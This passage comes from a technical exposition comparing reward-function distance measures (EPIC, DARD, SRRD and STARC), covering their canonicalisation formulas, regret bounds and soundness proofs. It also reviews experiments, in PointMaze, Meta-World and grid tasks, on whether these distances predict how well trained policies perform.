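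PointMaze also suits EPIC because its true reward depends on the current state and action but not on the next state, which isn't the case in every environment. Learned rewards therefore mostly ignore the next state too, so comparing them on impossible transitions does little harm. This probably explains why EPIC worked so well on learned rewards in the original PointMaze experiments and so badly in Bouncing Balls.

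### SRRD and incomplete logs

A log of transitions and their rewards lacks most of the values that EPIC needs. On a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, EPIC's averages could involve 40,000 transitions. An agent that moves one square at a time can make at most 400 of them, so even a complete log would contain no more than 1 per cent. DARD needs fewer transitions, but its fourth term includes some that the log will also lack.

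Nyanhongo and colleagues designed Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for this case. It uses the same correlation step, but its canonical reward has eight terms instead of four:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γ R(S₃, A, S₄) + γ² R(S₁, A, S₅) − γ R(S₂, A, S₆) + γ R(S₃, A, S₆) − γ² R(S₄, A, S₅)]

| Symbol | States it covers |
|---|---|
| S₁ | those that follow s′ |
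| S₂ | those that follow s, except where the run ends |
| S₃ | all states from which a transition in the log starts |
| S₄ | all states in which a transition in the log ends |
| S₅ | those that follow S₁ |
| S₆ | those that follow S₂ |

The first four terms of SRRD combine the earlier methods by averaging over the states that actually follow s and s′, as DARD does, and then subtracting an average over the whole sample, as EPIC does. These terms remove the potentials of s and s′ but leave the average potentials of S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄. Each of the four extra terms cancels one of those potentials and introduces the potential of its destination. The new potentials also cancel, because two of the extra terms end in S₅ with opposite signs and two end in S₆ with opposite signs.

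Six of the eight terms use transitions that follow the environment's dynamics, so a log is likely to contain them. The last two terms use transitions from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, which do not follow the dynamics. The log should still contain at least some of these transitions, because S₃ includes every state in S₂, and S₄ includes every state in S₁.

Nyanhongo and colleagues support the design with a theorem about two equivalent rewards recorded on the same transitions, assuming the log contains nearly all the transitions the dynamics allow. Relative to the size of the canonical reward, the shaping left after canonicalization is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward.

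This supports SRRD less than it appears to, because the proof gives all three methods the same worst-case limit, 2M, on the leftover shaping. The ranking comes from dividing that limit by the largest possible size of the canonical reward, which grows with the number of terms. SRRD has more terms, so its normalized limit is lower even though the leftover shaping could be just as large. According to the paper, the ranking may not hold in practice, so the evidence for SRRD is mainly experimental.

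### Testing SRRD

The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid and a simplified version of Bouncing Balls. In each of 200 trials, Nyanhongo and colleagues took a reward and a heavily shaped version of it, recorded a separate log for each with a random policy, and measured the distance between the two rewards on the transitions the logs shared. The correct distance was always zero. As the number of runs in each log rose from 1 to 2,000, SRRD's distance fell towards zero fastest, followed by DARD's and then EPIC's. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the logs always covered less than 10 per cent of all conceivable transitions, and EPIC did almost as badly as a correlation without canonicalisation.

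EPIC is inaccurate at low coverage partly because it divides each sum by the full number of samples, including the missing ones. Dividing by the number present generally made all three methods more accurate at low coverage, though SRRD remained the most accurate. Filling in the missing samples with a regression model also helped when the reward was a simple function of the state and action, but could reduce accuracy when it was not.

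A measure that always returned zero would have scored best in the first experiment, because that experiment included no pairs of rewards that were really different. The second experiment therefore tested whether the distances could be used to identify which agent a reward came from. Nyanhongo and colleagues created groups of agents with different behaviour, or took records of existing ones, in seven settings, from grids to the game StarCraft II and hospital records. In each setting, they obtained rewards for the agents' trajectories in four ways, three using inverse reinforcement learning and one using hand-written rules or game scores. They then assigned each test reward to the agent most common among its nearest neighbours.

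This gave 28 combinations of setting and reward type. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24. The average accuracy across all 28 was 67.3 per cent without canonicalisation, 69.9 per cent with EPIC, 70.0 per cent with DARD and 73.6 per cent with SRRD. SRRD's gains varied widely. In a simulated drone battle, one type of learned reward gave 63.7 per cent with EPIC and 78.3 per cent with SRRD, but on the hospital records the same type gave 61.4 per cent with EPIC and 60.9 per cent with SRRD.

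Neither experiment compares the distance with the return of policies trained on the rewards. SRRD's distances can also be far from correct. In a smaller test on a 15-by-15 grid, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared shaped samples of a single learned reward, so the correct distance was zero. SRRD gave 0.58 even when the log contained every possible transition. Its distances ranged from 0.56 to 0.64 depending on which policy recorded the log, while those from EPIC and DARD ranged from 0.63 to 0.70. SRRD did best, but a tester who saw 0.58 would conclude that the rewards had little in common.

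When the reward is a formula or a network that the tester can run, no rewards are missing, so SRRD loses its main advantage. It also takes more computation than EPIC. For each transition compared, the computation for EPIC's averages grows in proportion to the size of the second batch of samples, while for SRRD and DARD it grows with the square of that size.

### Noise or evidence

The choice between EPIC and DARD depends on whether the environment might change. Wulfe and colleagues argue that in many physical settings it won't change much between training and use. A car will not start to teleport, so the value a learned reward assigns to teleporting is noise, and including it makes good rewards look bad. Gleave and colleagues want a distance that remains informative in untested environments, so they treat a disagreement on a currently impossible transition as evidence of how the reward might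 fail later. Wulfe and colleagues concede that someone who knows nothing about the dynamics could justifiably treat two rewards as different even if they disagree only on impossible transitions.

Some transitions that are impossible in the original environment become possible when it changes, while others remain impossible. When the PointMaze wall moved, the agent could step through the place where it had been, but still could not jump from one end of the maze to the other. A transition model of the original maze would never predict that step, so DARD could miss a reward that was badly wrong there. EPIC's averages include both kinds of transition, but jumps far outnumber steps through the wall, so a large EPIC distance may be weak evidence that the rewards differ on transitions that a likely change would make possible.

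If the tester has some idea of how the environment could change, they can compute the DARD distance once for each likely environment, with a matching transition model and coverage distribution. This works because shaping cancels under any transition model. For PointMaze, it would mean simulating several positions of the wall. If nobody can list the likely changes, the tester can still compare the DARD and EPIC distances. A small DARD distance with a large EPIC distance, as with the regression reward in Bouncing Balls, suggests that the rewards agree on transitions that are possible now but disagree on ones that aren't. The tester can then look at the transitions with the largest disagreements and judge whether any of them could occur where the reward will be used.

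## What a small distance guarantees about behaviour

Someone who trusts a learned reward because it is only 0.1 from the reference needs to know how much return they could lose. Gleave and colleagues proved a limit for EPIC. It applies to the reward error:

J(reference best) − J(learned best) ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J | a policy's return under the reference reward |
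| D | the EPIC distance between the two rewards |
| ‖R‖ | the typical size of the reference reward: the square root of its average squared value over the coverage distribution |
| γ | the discount factor |
| K | the coverage constant |

K depends on how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the two best policies make. It is the smallest number such that, at every time step, the probability of either policy making any given transition is at most K times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution. If one of these policies is certain to make a particular transition at some step, and that transition makes up 1% of the coverage distribution, K is at least 100. If the coverage distribution leaves that transition out, no K is large enough and there is no bound.

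Mirage, the reward with a false goal behind the PointMaze wall, does not contradict the theorem, because its best policy stays at the false goal, which a random policy rarely visits. The bound therefore multiplies the small distance by a very large K.

### Why the bound holds

The proof has four steps, which in outline are:

1. Put both rewards in canonical form and divide each by its length. The straight-line distance between the results is 2D, so on an average transition they differ by at most 2D.
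2. Follow one of the best policies. It makes each transition at most K times as often as the coverage distribution does, so the two standardised rewards differ by at most 2KD on average at each step. The discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the policy's two returns differ by at most 2KD/(1 − γ).
3. Compare the two best policies. Under the learned reward, its own best policy does at least as well as the other one. It can do worse under the reference reward only because the two rewards value the policies differently. That difference can arise once for each policy, which doubles the limit to 4KD/(1 − γ).
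4. Return to the original scale by multiplying by the length of the canonical reference reward. The canonical formula has four terms, none longer than R itself, so this length is at most 4‖R‖.

In a continuous environment such as PointMaze, an optimal policy may follow a single path to which the coverage distribution gives zero probability, so K would be infinite. Gleave and colleagues therefore assume that rewards change gradually between nearby transitions. They replace K with a measure of how far the coverage distribution would have to move to match the policy's transitions. This adds a term to the bound that does not shrink with the distance between the rewards. A separate proof shows that regret still goes to zero as that distance does, as long as the coverage distribution gives some probability to every region.

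### The size of the bound in a small example

In the earlier three-state example, the reference reward for reaching A, B and C was 2, 1 and 0, the learned reward was 2, 0 and 1, and the EPIC distance was 0.5. If the agent has three actions, one for going to each state, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of state, action and next state. Uniform coverage gives each combination a share of 1/27, and a policy that stays in A always produces the same combination, so K is 27.

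The average squared reward is (4 + 1 + 0)/3, so ‖R‖ is about 1.29. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is

16 × 27 × 1.29 × 0.5 / 0.1 ≈ 2,800

The best possible return is 20, from earning 2 at every step, and the worst is 0. The loss therefore can't exceed 20, and a limit of 2,800 excludes no possible outcome. The limit falls below 20 only when the distance is less than about 0.0036, which requires a correlation of 0.99997.

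The bound is this large partly because the proof is loose. The fourth step allows the canonical reward to be four times as long as the original, or about 5.2, but here its length is 0.82. Using the real length lowers the bound to about 440. Only nine of the 27 combinations are possible, because each action leads to one state. Restricting coverage to those nine lowers K to 9 and the bound further, to about 150, which is still more than seven times the range of returns.

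The guarantee is weaker for larger problems, because K under uniform coverage can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, that is 40,000. A coverage distribution that resembled the best policies' transitions would give a much smaller K, but the tester would have to find those policies to construct it, which the method is meant to avoid.

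The bound is loose partly because it has to hold in many environments. Under uniform coverage, K is at most 27 for any dynamics with these states and actions, so the same limit applies if A becomes unreachable. In that case, the best policy for the learned reward goes to C and earns nothing, while the best policy for the reference reward goes to B and earns 10. Any bound that holds in both environments must allow for that loss of 10, even though the loss in the original environment is zero. A rollout test cannot guarantee anything across all these environments. But at the distances testers usually see, the theorem shows only that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

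### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues wanted a guarantee in both directions, and they measure regret differently. They take any two policies such that the learned reward ranks the second at least as high as the first. An agent optimising the learned reward might replace the first policy with the second. Its loss under the reference reward, as a share of the full range of returns, is

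[J(first) − J(second)] / [J(best) − J(worst)]

Worst-case regret is the largest value of this fraction over all such pairs of policies. It runs from 0 to 1.

The A, B, C example shows how much stricter this is. The agent goes to A under both rewards, so the ordinary regret is zero. But a policy that chooses between A and B at random at every step earns 10 under the learned reward, and so does a policy that always chooses C, so an agent could switch from the first to the second. Under the reference reward, the first earns 15 and the second earns 0. The switch loses 15 out of a possible 20, so the worst-case regret is 0.75. EPIC's distance of 0.5 is therefore reasonable if training may stop before it reaches the best policies, although it looked like a false alarm when judged by those policies alone.

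A distance is sound if there is some constant U for which

worst-case regret ≤ U × distance

for every pair of rewards. A small distance is then enough to ensure low regret, which rules out false positives. A distance is complete if there is also some positive constant L for which

worst-case regret ≥ L × distance

Completeness requires low regret to imply a small distance, which rules out false negatives. It also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if each gives all policies the same value. The constants relating distance to regret can depend on the environment but not on the rewards.

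A distance that ignores the dynamics cannot be complete in every environment. In the earlier example, where the next state is random whatever action the agent takes, a complete distance would have to be zero for every pair of rewards.

### A bound without soundness

EPIC is not sound in any environment, even though it has a regret bound. The bound does not guarantee soundness because it is proportional to ‖R‖, the size of the reward, which can be very large even when the agent's choices barely affect the return.

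Suppose a machine has two buttons and a light. The reference reward gives +1 for pressing the left button and −1 for pressing the right. After each press, the light turns green or red with equal probability, and the reference reward gives +10 for green and −10 for red. The learned reward treats the light the same way but swaps the rewards for the two buttons.

The agent cannot influence the coin, and the coin's payments average zero, so only the buttons affect the expected return. The learned reward's best policy presses the wrong button every time. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is −10, the worst possible, and the maximum is 10, so its normalised regret is 1.

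Yet the two rewards share almost all of their variation. Over all eight transitions, all of which can occur, the correlation is 0.98 and the EPIC distance is 0.10. If the light adds 100 to the reward instead of 10, the distance falls to 0.01 but the regret stays at 1, so no constant U can cover every such case. EPIC's own bound still holds because ‖R‖ grows exactly as fast as the distance shrinks. If a coin flip also sets the first light, K is 2 and the bound is 320 whether the light adds 10 or 100.

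Skalse and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. They take two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders, shrink both, and add to both the same large component, which doesn't affect any policy's expected return.

EPIC is not complete either, because it can assign a large distance to rewards that rank all policies alike. For example, with two states and two actions, a reward could be zero except for action 1 in state 1, where it is 1 if the agent stays in state 1 and 0.1 if it moves to state 2. A second reward swaps these two numbers. In any environment, both rewards give action 1 in state 1 a positive expected reward and everything else zero, so they rank all policies alike. With uniform coverage and a discount factor of 0.9, their EPIC distance is 0.70, about the same as for unrelated rewards. The swap preserves the ranking only because the rewards are zero everywhere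 else, and EPIC ignores only changes that preserve the ranking whatever reward they are applied to.

### Theoretical problems with DARD

DARD takes the dynamics into account, but Skalse and colleagues show that it is not complete in every environment. In their example, every action moves the agent from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. Two rewards are zero on these moves. On every impossible move, one reward gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. All policies have a return of zero under both rewards, so the distance between the rewards should be zero. With a discount factor of 0.9 and uniform coverage, the DARD distance is 0.998, almost the maximum.

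The example depends on a coverage distribution that pairs states at random, whereas Wulfe and colleagues took their transitions from policies. On the transitions that are possible in this loop, every term in DARD's formula is zero for both rewards, so the formula doesn't distinguish them. The weakness remains in environments with more choice, where two rewards can still have a positive distance even if they differ only on the impossible transitions in the formula's last term.

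DARD's canonical reward is not a shaped version of the original, because the last term in its formula depends on both the current and the next state in a way that potential shaping cannot. The canonical reward may therefore rank policies differently from the original. Applying the formula twice may also give a different result from applying it once. Wulfe and colleagues gave no regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues worry that some pairs of rewards might have a small DARD distance and unlimited regret, though they give no example.

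### Building a STARC distance

The light on the button machine illustrates a harmless difference that EPIC does not remove. For a given state and action, one can move reward between possible next states without changing the expected reward. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. It includes any change to the reward of an impossible transition, since that transition contributes nothing to the expected reward.

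Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances unaffected by these three differences.

The first step is canonicalisation. The simplest method, Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), uses a fixed policy, which can be any policy as long as it is the same for both rewards. Let V(s) be the return that this policy expects from state s under the reward in question. The canonical reward is

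C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ V(S′)]

where S′ is the state that the environment actually produces after action a in state s. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so the changes to the last two terms cancel the shaping in the first. What is left is the amount the agent gains or loses by taking action a once and then following the fixed policy, compared with following it from the start.

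The second step divides each canonical reward by its length, and the third measures the distance between the results. Testers can choose how to measure length and distance. If they use Euclidean (straight-line) measures for both, the distance ranges from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart.

For the cleaning robot, we can use "always tidy the study" as the fixed policy. Under the reference reward, the hall then has a value of 4 and the kitchen 10. The canonical reward for waiting in the hall is 0 − 4 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.4, and for going to the kitchen it is 0 − 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. The table compares these values with those for two faulty rewards from earlier, one that gives 1 for each step of waiting and one that gives 9 instead of 4 for the study.

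| Canonical reward | Reference | Waiting earns 1 | Study earns 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Tidy the study | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the kitchen | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| STARC distance from the reference | 0 | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| Worst-case regret | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |

The tenfold reward and the shaped reward from earlier would both correctly have a distance of zero. But the distance ranks the two faulty rewards in the wrong order. The waiting reward has a distance of only 0.20, although its best policy never leaves the hall and has the worst possible return. The reward that overvalues the study does less harm, yet its distance is almost seven times as large.

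This is consistent with the proof that every STARC distance is sound and complete, because soundness requires only that some constant U exists. In this flat, U must be at least 5. A tester who does not know U cannot tell whether a distance of 0.20 is small enough to be safe.

### Angles between rewards

Both the guarantees and their limits can be explained geometrically. Each policy can be represented by a list of the expected discounted number of times it makes each transition. Its expected return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for that transition. If each list is a point in space, the policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in which return increases.

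Two rewards rank all policies identically if they point in the same direction along this shape, and in reverse order if they point in opposite directions. Otherwise, the angle between them determines how much their rankings can disagree. Canonicalisation removes changes to a reward that point out of the space containing the shape, which don't affect the ranking. With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 4,096 numbers, but the canonical rewards vary in only 96 dimensions.

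Skalse and colleagues use this picture to prove completeness. When the learned and reference rewards point in different directions, one can move through the shape along a line where the learned reward stays constant and the reference reward falls. The reference reward falls faster when the angle between the two is larger. The shape always contains a ball, so there is room to move a certain distance along such a line and lose a certain amount of return.

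The proof of soundness resembles the one for EPIC but replaces ‖R‖ with the range of returns. This works because canonicalisation removes every harmless difference between rewards, so a canonical reward whose range of returns is zero must be zero everywhere. A canonical reward with a large norm therefore cannot have an arbitrarily small range of returns, whereas the rewards on the button machine could.

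The angle between the reference and the waiting reward is only about 11 degrees, but it matters so much because the robot's policies form a long, thin shape. The robot can go to the kitchen once, but it can wait at every step, for a discounted total of ten waits. Tilting the reward slightly towards waiting is enough to make the best point the far end of the shape, where the robot waits at every step.

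Any two pseudometrics that are both sound and complete are equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant multiple of the other. This follows because the first distance multiplied by its L is at most the worst-case regret, which is at most the second distance multiplied by its U, and the same holds with the two exchanged. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between rewards. That is fair for the question of which distances go to zero together with the regret, but it leaves open which of them is most useful at the distances that learned rewards actually have. The team's experiments show that this choice matters.

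### Tests in random environments

To see how well different distances track regret, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. In each environment they generated 16 pairs of random rewards. Two random rewards are usually almost unrelated, so they took 16 evenly spaced steps from the first reward of each pair to the second and compared the first reward with the reward at each step. This gave the 49,152 pairs mentioned earlier, which cover a wide range of distances.

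For each pair of rewards, they found the best policy for each one, computed its normalised regret under the other, and averaged the two regrets. The test therefore measures ordinary regret between best policies, not the worst-case regret in the theorems. They correlated this regret with 223 measures, which combined different methods of canonicalisation, normalisation and distance. The table gives a selection.

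| Canonicalisation | Straight-line length and distance | The same, weighted by transition probability | Sums of absolute values | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

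In their original forms, EPIC and DARD reach 0.778 and 0.782. STARC reaches 0.856 with the same Euclidean measures and 0.873 with sums of absolute values. It does better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations tried with both.

The second and fourth rows of numbers suggest where the advantage comes from. VAL without averaging over next states removes shaping but not redistribution, and in the first column it does no better than DARD, so the averaging accounts for the whole gain. In these environments an action can usually lead to only about five of the 32 states, so roughly five in six of the transitions that unweighted EPIC compares cannot happen. Weighting each transition by its probability closes more than half the gap between EPIC and STARC. A tester who follows Gleave and colleagues' advice to concentrate on plausible transitions may therefore already get much of the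 benefit.

The combination with the highest correlation, 0.876, is not a STARC distance, because it leaves redistribution in place. Correlations for the normalised STARC distances range from 0.707 to 0.873, although in theory these distances are all equivalent up to constants. Without normalisation, VAL's correlation falls to 0.17 or less. Skalse and colleagues call their evidence on which version works best indicative and not conclusive.

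### An estimate that misses zero

Nobody can compute these averages exactly in a large environment. Skalse and colleagues ran a test with continuous states and actions in Reacher, the simulated arm. The reference reward depended on the distance to the target and penalised large actions. They compared it with four hand-made rewards, using VAL with a random policy and straight-line measures.

| Reward compared with the reference | Estimated distance | Expected distance |
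|---|---|---|
| The reference with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| A second target added, with less weight than the first | 1.26 | fairly small |
| A random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| The negative of the reference | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but a reward equivalent to the reference has an estimated distance of 0.90, well over half that of an unrelated reward. Skalse and colleagues think this happens because the calculation adds up absolute differences, so errors in the estimates accumulate instead of cancelling. They consider this acceptable for ranking rewards, but it is a serious problem for anyone using the guarantee, because a tester who sees 0.90 cannot tell a perfect reward from a poor one.

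EPIC did not have this difficulty on PointMass, because its estimates cancel shaping even when the sample is small. VAL cancels shaping only to the extent that its two estimated value functions are accurate.

### Dependence on one environment

STARC's guarantees hold only for the dynamics used to compute it. Suppose a learned reward matches the robot's reference reward but omits the penalty of 50 for jamming the kitchen door. In a flat where the door never jams, the STARC distance is correctly zero. In a flat where it jams on one attempt in five, going to the kitchen is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 50 = −2.8 under the reference reward. The robot should instead tidy the study, which is worth 4, but a robot that optimises the learned reward will still go to the kitchen.

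Skalse and colleagues reply that a tester can compute the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used. The tester only needs to sample transitions from that environment, which anyone who can train a policy there can already do, and does not need a formula for its dynamics. They therefore do not consider the distance's dependence on the dynamics a meaningful limitation.

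That answers the objection for a known environment. For an unknown one, they point to distances that, like EPIC, remove only differences in shaping and scale. They extended EPIC's regret bound to all such distances and to any two policies that the learned reward ranks in the relevant order, under any dynamics. But the extended bound is still proportional to the size of the reward, so it has the same weakness as in the button machine example. A tester who wants a guarantee for many environments therefore has to accept a weaker one than is available for a single known environment.

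### The cost of a value function

Nyanhongo and colleagues, who developed SRRD for incomplete logs, object to STARC's use of value functions. In a small environment, computing a policy's value is iterative and can take about as much work as finding a good policy. In a large one, it means training a neural network. They call this "somewhat contradictory" for a method meant to avoid training, and describe STARC's improvement over EPIC and DARD as marginal. SRRD has an upper bound on regret, as EPIC does, and needs no value function.

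Raising the correlation from 0.778 to 0.856 is a larger improvement than "marginal" suggests, because it reduces the unexplained variation in regret from about 39 per cent to about 27 per cent. Evaluating a policy is also easier than training one, because the policy stays the same throughout. Skalse and colleagues used a random policy, which visits a variety of states without learning how to reach them. An agent learning to maximise a reward has to discover good behaviour, and it may fail for the same reasons that make rollout tests unreliable.

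They also suggest estimating the value function in a different environment designed to make this easy. Shaping still cancels, but their proof does not cover redistribution in this case, and redistribution can make the suggestion fail. Two rewards that differ only on a transition impossible in the target environment should have a distance of zero. If that transition is possible in the easier environment, the two value functions will differ, and the canonical rewards may differ too.

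The objection about training is therefore strongest where the environment is large and the value function is hard to estimate. STARC does not require finding a good policy, but it does require a learned approximation for each reward, and the resulting distance can be far from the true one, as the 0.90 in Reacher shows.

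## Whether the distance predicts how trained policies perform

The bounds in the previous section are too loose to show what a distance of 0.1 or 0.3 means in practice. Finding out requires experiments that measure how far several learned rewards are from the reference, train policies on each, and check whether the nearer rewards produced better policies. Skalse and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between distance and regret in random environments, but they computed every optimal policy exactly, without the optimisation error that ordinary training adds.

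### Four learned rewards in PointMaze

The most favourable evidence comes from PointMaze, where Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards and trained nine policies on each in two mazes. The table gives each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from a random policy, and the trained policies' average true return with its 95 per cent interval.

| Learned reward | Distance | Return, same maze | Return, wall moved |
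|---|---|---|---|
| Reward labels | 0.036 | −5.47 (−6.26 to −4.70) | −6.30 (−6.83 to −5.63) |
| Preferences | 0.069 | −5.57 (−5.90 to −5.26) | −5.04 (−5.22 to −4.88) |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | −27.3 (−27.3 to −27.3) | −22.7 (−22.8 to −22.7) |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | −30.7 (−31.7 to −29.9) | −29.0 (−29.8 to −28.0) |

In the first maze, the order of the returns exactly matches the order of the distances. The second maze was not used to learn the rewards or measure the distances, but policies trained there on the two near rewards still performed well, and those trained on the two far rewards still failed. The distance also showed that the AIRL rewards were poor, even though the policies AIRL trained alongside them had performed excellently.

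But four rewards are too few to show much. A random ranking would put the two good rewards nearest one time in six. Training nine policies per reward makes each return more precise, but it doesn't add rewards. Both bad rewards also came from the same method, AIRL, which learned from an expert's demonstrations. The other two methods learned from labels or comparisons computed from the true reward, so anything that distinguishes these two kinds of method would have predicted the returns equally well. The simpler distances, ERC and NPEC, put the four rewards in the same order on these transitions, so the experiment provides no evidence that EPIC predicts returns better than they do.

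For the two rewards near the true reward, the distance did not predict which would train the better policy. The reward learned from labels is about half as far from the true reward as the one learned from preferences. But policies trained on the two had indistinguishable returns in the first maze, and in the second the preference-learned reward did clearly better. No reward in the table has a distance between 0.07 and 0.57, the range where a tester would most need guidance.

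Gleave and colleagues partly filled this gap by saving each reward at intervals during learning and training policies on the saved versions. Distance and regret fell together, quickly for the two good methods and more slowly and erratically for AIRL. This is probably the best evidence, because it includes intermediate rewards. However, successive versions of one reward are not independent, and two quantities that both improve during learning will appear related. Gleave and colleagues also presented the results as curves, without a correlation coefficient.

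EPIC did less well in a later experiment in Reacher, where it could not distinguish between two rewards even though policies trained on one averaged a return of 82.3 and policies trained on the other averaged 32.8.

### Rewards written and revised by language models

In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reported a much larger test with a different result. The test covered Eureka and three similar methods, in which a language model writes and revises a reward without seeing the reference reward supplied with the benchmark. The researchers ran each method for five rounds with ten seeds on ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks and four simulated movement tasks. They computed the EPIC distance between the reference and the best reward of each round.

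On the robot-arm tasks, the average distance was about 0.2 for three of the methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On the movement tasks, it was between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. A distance of 0.2 means a correlation of 0.92 with the reference after canonicalisation, and 0.65 means about 0.16. The language models' rewards therefore closely resembled the reference.

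Revision generally did not bring the rewards closer to the reference. On the robot-arm tasks, every method's average distance rose slightly over the five rounds, by up to 0.06. The distance fell significantly in 1 of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in 10, while chance alone would produce about one of each. On the movement tasks, two methods moved away from the reference, one stayed level, and one, CARD, moved 0.10 closer. CARD's improvement came mainly from two tasks where its first rewards were little better than random.

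Distance also did not predict the benchmark's score for the trained policies. If policies trained on nearer rewards scored higher, the rank correlation between distance and score would be strongly negative. It was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the movement tasks. On individual tasks it went as low as −0.4 and as high as +0.4, so a tester could not know in advance whether a small distance indicated a higher or lower score.

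### Coverage, range and score

This analysis could have missed a real relationship because all the transitions came from competent policies, which move the robot arm straight to the object. A new policy spends most of its training elsewhere, and the reward's values there help determine whether it ever finds the object. A reward could match the reference along the competent path and give no guidance anywhere else. The researchers also used only 128 samples for canonicalisation, compared with 32,768 in the standard version of EPIC, and the extra noise would weaken any correlation. Narrow coverage cannot be the whole explanation, though, because transitions from the expert alone were enough to separate the good rewards from the bad ones in PointMaze. Measuring the same rewards on transitions from random and half-trained policies would show how much the coverage matters.

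A second possibility is that the rewards were too similar. The analysis includes only the best reward of each round and leaves out most of the failures, such as the Eureka candidate described earlier whose policy never pressed the button. If distance and score had a correlation of −0.7 across all candidates, and the distances of the best rewards were a quarter as spread out, the correlation among the best rewards would be only about −0.24. This assumes a linear relationship with even scatter. The scores were also bunched together, because the standard methods already come close to the maximum on six of the ten robot-arm tasks.

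This would reconcile the two studies, since EPIC can distinguish a reward at distance 0.05 from one at 0.6 in PointMaze, and the near pair there behaved much like the language models' rewards. But the movement tasks had a wider range, including some of CARD's nearly random first rewards, and the correlation was no better.

A third problem is that the benchmark's score and its reference reward measure different things. On the robot-arm tasks, the reference gives up to 10 at every step for reaching, grasping and placing. The score is the share of runs in which the robot meets the success condition on at least one step. A robot that succeeds once and then knocks the object away counts as a success but earns a poor return under the reference. On the movement tasks, the reference subtracts a penalty for effort that the score ignores. EPIC's regret bound applies to the return under the reference,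 so even a perfect distance might not predict this score. Some of the reference rewards also have serious flaws. The researchers also stopped training early based on the score, which would hide the damage from any reward that makes a policy worse later on. Correlating the distances with the policies' returns under the reference would be a fairer test.

### Equivalent rewards that teach at different speeds

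The main objection is that EPIC ignores potential shaping, which can change how fast a policy learns and whether it learns at all. This objection would remain even with ideal coverage, varied rewards and the right score.

Methods such as Eureka keep the reward that produces the best policy within a fixed training budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces this idea to Singh and colleagues, who in 2009 distinguished between the reward used to train an agent and the "fitness" its designer uses to judge it. They searched through many rewards, trained an agent on each, and kept the one whose agent had the highest fitness over its lifetime. That reward need not resemble the fitness, because it has to suit a particular learner with limited time. There is therefore no reason to expect such a search to reduce the distance to the reference reward.

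In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how much equivalent rewards can differ in practice. They trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid to a goal. In one task a wall with a single opening blocks the way, and in the other the barrier is a strip of lava that ends the run if the agent steps into it. The agent sees only a small square of the grid and earns a reward for reaching the goal, with a deduction for the time taken.

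The researchers compared this plain reward with two shaped versions. The potential used for shaping rises as the agent gets closer to the goal, measured by straight-line distance in one version and by the shortest walkable path in the other. All three rewards are equivalent, apart from a small effect of the time limit, so the correct EPIC distance between any two of them is zero. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training, with ten runs per entry.

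| Task and view | Plain reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 squares visible | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 squares visible | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 squares visible | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 squares visible | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava task, agents trained on the plain reward mostly failed because they never found the opening. With the larger view, 88 per cent of the runs that ran out of time ended on the near side of the lava. The shortest-path potential leads the agent through the opening, whereas the straight-line potential can lead it to the barrier. With the wall and the larger view, the plain reward was already enough, so there was little for shaping to improve.

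The shortest-path potential did not always help. With the wall and the smaller view, three of the ten agents trained with it went round in loops and never learned the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected discounting, which gives an agent far from the goal a small bonus even for standing still. They shifted the potential to turn this bonus into a penalty, but two of ten new agents still never learned. The cause is unknown, and with so few runs the drop in average success could be due to chance.

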